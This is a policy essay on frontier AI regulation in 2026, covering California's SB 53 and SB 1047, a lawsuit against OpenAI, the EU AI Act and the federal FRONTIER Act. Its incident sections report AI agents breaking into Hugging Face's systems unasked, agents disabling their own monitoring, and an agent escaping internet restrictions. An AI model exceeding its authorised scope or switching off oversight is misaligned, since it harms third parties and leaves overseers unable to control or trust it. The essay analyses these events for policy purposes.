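A duty to report would hardly have brought this news out faster. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, well inside the 15 days that SB 53 normally allows. The lack of such a duty matters more for incidents that no victim has publicised. OpenAI later told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly,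 and more than outside researchers had found. These are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks, and many may have been minor. But a government seeking early warning would have wanted to hear about them, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any that caused no injury and involved no deception.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed the first, SB 1047. He has a good case on reporting. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any "safety incident" that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had happened yet. These incidents included a model autonomously doing something its user had not requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The break-in seems to fit both, as long as the model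 was above the bill's thresholds.

SB 1047's better-known rule, the bar on releasing a dangerous model, would not have applied here because it exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation, and these agents were under evaluation. The bill's duties on safety protocols, cybersecurity and shutdown, which a developer had to meet before training began, might have prevented the break-in. It is uncertain whether such a protocol would have led OpenAI to contain its agents any better, because the state now alleges that OpenAI did not follow the monitoring and isolation policies it already had.

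The break-in counts against part of the compromise that followed Newsom's veto. The legislature kept incident reports but tied most of them to injuries, so most reports are due only after someone has been hurt, too late to help prevent that injury.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to amend SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law and that it had once fought SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, when the bill in question was SB 1047.

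OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", which it defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger protection throughout development to stop models from getting around a company's internal security.

The proposal would apply to models before release, where SB 53 requires little. The words "could bypass" would cover failed attacks as well as successful ones, even if no one was hurt. In these respects the proposal is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, the law California enacted.

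Other incidents that year show that the definition is still narrow. The complaint in a separate lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists several that it attributes to the leading companies' models. OpenAI's wording would cover unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, but not a false tip to the Philadelphia police, because nobody's confidential information was at stake. An attack on the developer's own systems would not be a "serious incident" either, since no third party is involved, although OpenAI's request on internal security partly addresses that. A duty to monitor also does not by itself require a developer to tell anyone what it finds.

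Companies sometimes ask for regulation they already comply with, partly to burden their rivals. That may partly explain OpenAI's request, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar break-outs and OpenAI was already tightening its own monitoring. OpenAI also risked little by asking when it did. California's legislature can pass few bills after 31 August in even-numbered years, so a request made ten days earlier was in practice a request for 2027. But a company that only wanted to look cooperative could have asked for something vaguer. Under OpenAI's wording, an incident like its own would trigger the new duty.

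### California sues under older laws

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and disclosed on 1 October that he had subpoenaed the company, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's foundation and its company in San Francisco Superior Court.

Bonta made two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He says OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as polluting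 a river. For this claim, the state has to persuade the court that the harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

Neither claim is under SB 53. The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on nuisance. A breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could in principle use a violation of SB 53 to support that claim. But the older laws were enough for Bonta to bring this case. They have no compute threshold or list of reportable incidents, and they apply whether or not OpenAI had released the model.

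They also allow an injunction, which SB 53 does not. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits it made through the alleged misconduct. New York dropped the power to seek injunctions from its RAISE Act, but California's attorney general, Bonta, is seeking one under laws that were not written with AI in mind. The injunction matters much more than the penalties he requests, which are only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. Misleading statements could raise the total a great deal, because California courts have sometimes counted each deceptive communication separately.

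### Safety documents as evidence

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. The complaint contrasts the company's assurances about close monitoring and secure test environments with what happened in July, and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two other OpenAI disclosures that Bonta cites against the company. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

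If the court accepts the claim about misleading statements, a safety promise could bind a company in California even where no AI law requires the company to make one. Voluntary frameworks would then have more legal weight than they seemed to have in 2023. Every developer that sells to Californians would have to consider whether its promises could bind it, including developers with models below the compute thresholds.

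A company's lawyers might respond by publishing less. OpenAI did not have to publish its report on the agents that disabled its monitoring, and that report is now part of a case against it. But Bonta is trying to make silence risky too. His complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. That leaves companies with an unattractive middle option, which is to disclose enough to seem open but keep their statements too general for anyone to prove false.

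OpenAI disputes this account of its behaviour, and no court has ruled on it. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the leading developers had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. His complaint about being singled out has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But the state's case depends on what OpenAI promised and did, so a rival's similar failure is a weak defence.

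Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he approved the company's 2025 restructuring through a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model. He also had reasons to hesitate before suing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. His decision to sue anyway shows that he is willing to enforce at least some rules.

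Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI's business, under the Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs include the Alliance for Secure AI, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is among their lawyers. Some safety advocates are thus asking a judge to impose a duty to stop, after failing to get one from any American legislature and with Anthropic's promise to pause now subject to conditions. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property.

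### Europe's powers arrive in August

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. It can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, demand documents and information, and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine a developer that gives false information or refuses access.

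When OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas with redacted messages, his next step was to complain about the redactions in a lawsuit. In the same position, the Commission could threaten a specific fine for an inadequate answer and ask to examine the model as well as the paperwork.

The European rules on incidents are also broader in that the code of practice requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody is injured. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that a company has built but not yet offered in Europe. Companies that sign the code promise to assess risks during development too, so the better question under the code is whether OpenAI's testing in July met the company's own standard of acceptable risk.

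A request for information is the Commission's mildest formal step, and it may talk with the developer informally before sending one. The Act doesn't require it to publish these requests or talks. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell how active European enforcement is in its first months, and the Commission's new powers will be hard to judge until it uses one publicly.

### Why OpenAI held back the Astra models

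In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Reuters reported that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The version that OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses requests for advanced help with hacking.

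This looks like an application of the 2023 if-then rule, since the company had named a capability level in advance, a model reached it, and access became narrower. The British institute later found a large difference in ability between Astra and its predecessor in simulated attacks, which supports the designation independently of the July break-in.

The framework only partly explains what OpenAI did. The April 2025 version required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for one. OpenAI did halt some work, but Constantin reports that by late August it was rewriting its safety rules because of the break-in. An outsider therefore can't easily tell whether OpenAI met the old condition or replaced it. Most likely, the framework supplied the category and the break-in made the company apply it strictly. Without the break-in, OpenAI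 might still have called Astra Critical, but its managers would have had much less reason to err on the side of caution.

The framework explains even less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Preparedness Framework does not assess this kind of control problem. The Frontier Governance Framework has a loss-of-control category, but OpenAI had not published a tier in it for any model, so there is no public sign that this framework led to the decision.

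Fear of another incident is a better explanation. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access, and the company had paused much of its work with its most capable models. Bonta was already investigating by then. Few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't asked for, so a model known to exceed its instructions would also have been a poor product, whatever regulators thought. Each of these gave OpenAI a reason to act as it did, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each one mattered.

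It may not matter much to the public whether a written rule or the memory of an embarrassing summer kept the model back in October, but it matters for the next model. The memory will fade, and a rival's launch can add to the pressure to release, but a written rule still applies under that pressure. If OpenAI had answered Johnston's complaint about the missing tiers by publicly rating GPT-6.1 Astra for loss of control and naming the tier at which it would hold a model back, a later decision to release it would have had to meet a public standard.

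### What California can verify

On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on how to put SB 53 into practice. *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a bargain. California trusts developers, who have most of the technical knowledge, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. In return, government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues argue that legislators who act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed. They present the bargain as an answer to this problem because a law that produces evidence now can support better rules later.

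That description is compatible with ARI's statement a year earlier that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, because the two concern different kinds of claim. Officials can check whether a company has published a framework and whether its reports on new models match it, as the Midas Project did without any official powers. They can also compare incident reports with one another. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains. Those summaries are the state's most regular source of information about models that nobody outside the company has used.

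Checking whether a summary is complete is much harder. Officials cannot repeat the tests behind it, because the law does not give the state access to the model, and they cannot count the incidents that a company decided were too minor to report. Bonta's office learned of the more than 80 losses of control during an investigation that began only after a victim had gone public. In the bargain that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the trust was in place from January, but much of the verification still depends on subpoenas, leaks and luck.

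They largely concede this in their own list of unfinished work. They argue that California needs more organisations that can evaluate models, must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and has to prepare for AI systems that take over AI research. They consider SB 53 a critical first step and think more should follow. Governor Newsom, who signed the law, said more bluntly that it "does a little, not enough".

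Much depends on choices that officials make without a new statute, such as how much detail they expect in a framework and which incident reports they examine first. Some of the people who know most about those choices now have a say in them. Michael Chen, a member of the report's writing group, has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another member, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is at OpenAI. Two more have gone to Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Whatever the safety community lost in Washington, people close to it are now working on California's law, both for the state and for the companies it regulates. The state will need some of that expertise to judge whether a risk assessment is thorough or just well written.

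## April to December 2026: Washington takes up the ideas again

By April 2026, when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release, the Trump administration had spent more than a year removing Biden's AI rules and discouraging states from writing their own. The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities worried officials who had little interest in AI safety but wanted to stop hackers.

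In early June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Companies can let agencies examine the model itself before release, with an emphasis on cybersecurity, whereas Biden's 2023 order required developers to give the government their own test results.

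### What the reviews leave out

By June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American institute, was working with Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It had agreements with five companies in all in 2026. The Commerce Department had told it in 2025 to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

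That list did not include loss of control, and a review of hacking ability is a poor substitute for testing it. Telling a model to break into a network shows whether it can, but testers need a different test to learn whether it would do so unasked, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July.

Reviews before release also miss models that a company uses only internally. Leicht described federal policy that summer as licensing by executive decision, harsh at times but lax once politicians lost interest or companies kept their best models in-house. Pressure from officials may make a voluntary review hard for a company to refuse, but it lasts only as long as they are paying attention. Even after a bad result, the company still decides whether to release the model.

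### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. They then split it into separate bills, and on 23 July they introduced the rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

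The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its duties increase with the developer's size.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risk from internal use |
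| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Outside assessment of its safeguards, at least every six months |

A start-up with billions of dollars from investors would have the duties of a large developer once it had earned $50 million in three years. Under the state laws, it would have those duties only after earning $500 million in a single year.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the compute threshold at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The Under Secretary would have to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, even though those are a reason to lower the threshold.

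The bill is stronger on frameworks than the three state laws, none of which sets minimum requirements for them. The Under Secretary would have to set such requirements within 180 days of enactment. Depending on those requirements, a company might no longer be able to comply by promising to consider its options.

As in Illinois, a yearly audit would check whether large developers followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A model worth $200 billion to society could pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. A fixed limit on acceptable risk might not allow this.

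The organisation would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill sets no penalty for rejecting the advice, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory. An organisation could lose its licence if it approved a model with inadequate safeguards, which would give it a reason to be strict. It would also be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should reassure the small research groups that CSIS worried about.

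The definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report the July break-in if either model involved was above the threshold. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day counts as another violation, so failing to comply for a month could cost $30 million. The federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, could also seek injunctions.

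A large developer would have to register its owners, offices and contacts before developing a frontier model, but it still wouldn't have to report its training runs or computing clusters to the government.

### A federal power to stop a model

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". None of the state laws gives an official this power. The bill sets the same minimum harm for a catastrophe as California's law does. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

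The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A Secretary could read this as covering any serious risk that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A company would argue that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close. A power usable only in the last days before a catastrophe would be much less useful than the 2023 proposals, which called for a pause before anyone could steal or misuse the model.

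Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. The developer in the earlier example, which would lose $400 million by holding a model back for a month, would pay up to $300 million for ignoring the order that long. A manager who cared only about the company's money might still release the model, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would end much of the improvised licensing that Leicht complained about, but it would leave the decision to one person, the Secretary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced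 his decisions on chip exports.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Center less than it had hoped to get from the June draft. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, that draft would have written the Center into law, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of audits and transparency. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the Center and gives these duties to the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints. The Center might still do the technical work, but the bill wouldn't stop a Secretary from closing it.

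### How Section 9(b) would affect the states

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. It has no end date, while the June draft would have preempted a wider range of laws on AI development for only three years.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause is meant to cover. A state might argue that a duty it had already enacted wasn't "new", but the sponsors' stated purpose would count against that argument.

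The clause could also remove state duties before the federal ones begin. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the ban would apply immediately, but the channel for reporting incidents might not open until 30 June and developers wouldn't need a framework until 1 January 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wanted the state laws to stay in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

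Utah's HB 286 is a useful test of the clause because a Republican, Representative Doug Fiefia, wrote it and it uses the same compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes its contents. The bill never became law, but Fiefia won a seat in the state senate and could reintroduce it. The table shows what would probably happen to each part of the bill under Section 9(b) and under the alternative Trahan proposed in November.

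| Part of HB 286 | Federal bill | Under Section 9(b) | Under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Framework with federal minimum requirements | Void | Stands if more protective |
| Incident reports within 15 days | 72 hours | Void | Gives way, unless it covers more incidents |
| Child protection plan for large chatbots | None | Stands | Stands |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | None | Probably stands | Stands |

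A stronger federal rule on incident reports would replace Utah's, but states couldn't set stricter rules. If Fiefia's next bill required reports within 24 hours, Section 9(b) would void that deadline too, and developers in Utah would have 72 hours. A federal audit on similar terms would replace Illinois's, and New York's new office could no longer add its own reporting duties. If a later Congress or administration weakened the federal version, the states couldn't restore what they had.

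Section 9(b) might still let states impose a simple ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, since that isn't a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. Every state has so far declined to keep such a ban in law. But another clause protects state rules on how people use AI only if they place no substantive obligations on developers over a model's "release", and a company would certainly cite that proviso in court. Laws that don't target AI developers would survive in any case, including the ones that California's attorney general used against OpenAI.

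The federal government can also stop a state law without preempting it. On 12 February, the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

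### The floor proposed in November

On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary of the bill, with "floor preemption" in place of Section 9(b). The federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not released the full text.

Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose a state law covers models above 10²⁵ operations but gives developers 15 days to report an incident. It would cover more models than the federal law but let developers report later. A court that compared the two laws as wholes could reasonably decide either way. If it compared them clause by clause, a developer might have to follow the state's threshold and the federal deadline.

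A federal floor also gives the industry much less of what it wants, because states could keep stricter laws and companies would still have to follow different rules in different states. Using its own assumptions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

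### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill was still unfinished on 1 December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, Trahan wanted broader incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

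Democrats won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes but would need four Republican senators. If Trump vetoed it, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place may well face a veto.

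The new majority can do more through oversight, which does not need the president's signature. Committee chairs can subpoena companies and hold hearings, and Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen House members, plans to investigate the causes of incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, so federal preemption would now restrict more legislatures that want to regulate AI. That gives Democrats in Congress another reason to prefer a federal minimum that states can exceed.

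### Who carried the ideas this time

Companies played a larger part than in 2023. Anthropic's decision on Mythos prompted the renewed interest, and companies supply the models that the government reviews. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary form of this agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Each company sets its own rules under the accord, and the auditor and committee can tell the company when it is breaking them.

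OpenAI argues for building national rules from the states upward, which it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress is slow, states can pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice, and Congress can later adopt that standard. The federal bill's history partly supports this argument. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who thought the bill's frontier provisions drew on the California, New York and Illinois laws.

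The argument also suits a company that operates in every state, because matching laws are cheaper to follow. It works less well once a state adds its own requirement, as Illinois did with audits. Reverse federalism can then mean either that the strictest state sets the standard or that Congress adopts the requirements the states share and preempts the rest. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September, but advocates of stronger state laws have reason to ask which of these outcomes it would accept.

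Support from security officials made the ideas politically safer to back. Leicht points to Emil Michael at the Pentagon and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as AI security hawks who are hard to dismiss as members of the safety movement. Five days after the accord, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". When officials like these decide what to test, they are likely to cover hacking and weapons before loss of control.

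Members of Congress wrote the ideas into a bill that covered loss of control. When the bill came out, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of its sponsors, cited that week's news of an AI system escaping its developer's test environment, according to Rep. Trahan's office. The federal draft borrowed from state laws that safety advocates had helped write, so some of their work reached Congress indirectly. But several of the best-known safety groups opposed the draft.

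### The case for and against the safety groups' opposition

Leicht thinks the opponents handled the June draft badly. He accepts that preemption was a real drawback, but says the draft also offered real safety gains because it would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws and strengthened the Center. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, which Leicht says ignored the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings.

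He attributes the campaign to two decisions. The groups held out because they believed a later deal would be better than an early one. They had also allied with child-safety groups, unions and populists to defeat a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Most of those allies would never accept preemption in return for rules on frontier models, so the safety groups couldn't bargain without losing them. He considers both decisions defensible but worries that politicians with new ideas about AI safety will now expect attack ads.

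Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". He argued that it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, and that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because he thought a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law.

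Events so far support the groups' bet, since the terms did improve. The July bill narrowed preemption to three areas but made it permanent. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) welcomed the progress and asked for more. In November Trahan offered the floor. The break-in at Hugging Face and the election probably contributed more to these changes than the advertisements did.

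But the improved draft may not become law, because the floor could lead the bill's Republican co-author to withdraw support and the president to refuse to sign it. If the bill fails, the states will keep their current laws, as Carson wanted. There will still be no outside assessment of whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and no American official with clear power to stop a dangerous model.

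## Why some parts lasted and others were emptied

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has lasted best of everything the researchers proposed in 2023. Three American states, South Korea and the FRONTIER Act all use it. But no state law itself bars a developer from releasing a model that the developer's own tests show to be dangerous.

Scholars have studied similar losses in tax reform, civil rights law and pollution control. Their work and critics' complaints about AI policy suggest five explanations.

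| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal footing and organised supporters make rules last | Rules survive if they are hard to repeal and somebody gains from keeping them | A rule with neither survives a hostile government |
| Organisations display rules they don't follow | Conduct departs from the rules most where outsiders can't look | Companies keep costly promises that nobody can check |
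| Rules keep their form while their purpose or surroundings change | A rule loses its effect although nobody has struck out a clause | Drafters openly remove the operative part |
| Regulated companies define compliance | Officials and courts accept what companies already do | A court rules against a company that has all the right documents |
| Only what suits the largest developers passes | Every duty that becomes law costs the leaders little | A legislature enacts a duty that the leaders fought |

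### Supporters with something to lose

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. According to a summary by Brown University, where he teaches, his book *Reforms at Risk* argues that the reforms that last break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups around a policy. Airline deregulation did this thoroughly. Kelman (2008) recounts in *How to sustain reforms* that deregulation eliminated the agency that had defended the old system, drove the airlines that had benefited most from regulation into bankruptcy and brought in new airlines.

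Most of the reforms in the book did worse, often without being repealed. Patashnik calls one way this happens "smothering", in which the law stays on the books while later policies destroy its spirit.

Patashnik told the Niskanen Center's podcast that in its first ten years a federal programme has a four to five per cent chance each year of dying or changing substantially. At 4.5 per cent a year, about 37 per cent of programmes would do so within the decade (1 − 0.955¹⁰). None of the AI laws is three years old. He added that Congress is more likely to repeal laws that only one party supported, and that policies run into trouble when many people share the benefits and a few bear large costs. A duty to hold back a dangerous model is such a policy, because everyone gains a little from avoiding a disaster while one company may lose hundreds of millions of dollars. An audit requirement is different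 because it creates work for auditors, who will lobby to keep it.

The testing institutes don't clearly fit the explanation that rules last when they have supporters, because they survived without a statute or an industry that depended on them. Security officials wanted to keep them, but if anyone who keeps a rule counts as a supporter, the explanation can't be disproved. A fair test would identify a rule's supporters before the next government takes office.

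In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer discuss deck stacking, in which the winners of a legislative fight write procedures meant to keep their side in charge afterwards. They think it can rarely lock in a result, and their account of the Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows that people who keep their access may not keep the rule. The Republicans kept the White House in 1988, but the new president, George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the act passed, pushed for new corporate tax loopholes that undermined it. Anthropic's pause promise was similarly dropped in a revision led by someone who had helped METR with the original idea.

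### Rules for display

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them, and then protect their daily work from those rules. In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of this practice, known as decoupling. An organisation may have a policy and not carry it out, or it may carry out a policy faithfully that does little for its stated goal. Bromley and Powell thought the second form was becoming more common as outsiders checked on organisations more.

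OpenAI's missing risk tiers would be an example of the first form if the company skipped the assessments. The second form is the larger danger for the AI laws. Companies can avoid fines by making vague promises, so the Illinois auditors may find fewer breaches each year while the frameworks become less useful. This prediction will be wrong if the frameworks become more specific once audits begin in 2028.

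The gaps in companies' changelogs could also have a more innocent cause. Zhu considers structural secrecy, an idea from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch decision. In a specialised organisation, no one sees all the changes, so the person writing the changelog leaves some out. Weakenings would then be left out no more often than strengthenings. Decoupling predicts that bad news will be harder to find. By the stricter of Zhu's measures, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of eight revisions. The evidence favours decoupling only slightly, because there are few revisions and the two rates are similar by the lenient measure.

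Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos counts somewhat against the whole explanation, because the company gave up sales that no authority could have forced it to give up. But it did so publicly, and a costly promise kept in private would be a harder test of the explanation. Outsiders seldom hear about such promises.

### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The chemical industry provides a precedent with data. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989, the industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices.

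The codes specified practices but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment, but no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

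In a 2000 paper, King and Lenox tested the programme using 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which plants report their emissions. Their sample had 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of those companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity before adding them up, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of alcohol.

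Large plants and some kinds of plant naturally emit more. For each industry sector and year, King and Lenox therefore estimated the emissions to expect from a plant with *s* employees:

*E*\* = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

A plant's relative emissions are the difference between its actual emissions and *E*\*, put on a standard scale. A company's score is the average of its plants' relative emissions, with more weight given to bigger plants. Its improvement is the fall in that score from one year to the next.

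Companies were more likely to join if they were dirtier than others in their sector. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, as they have the most to lose when the public blames a whole industry. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year (standard error 0.014). This gap is small, about a ninth of the usual variation in yearly improvement. In a stricter analysis that compared each company with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. King and Lenox therefore advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than non-members.

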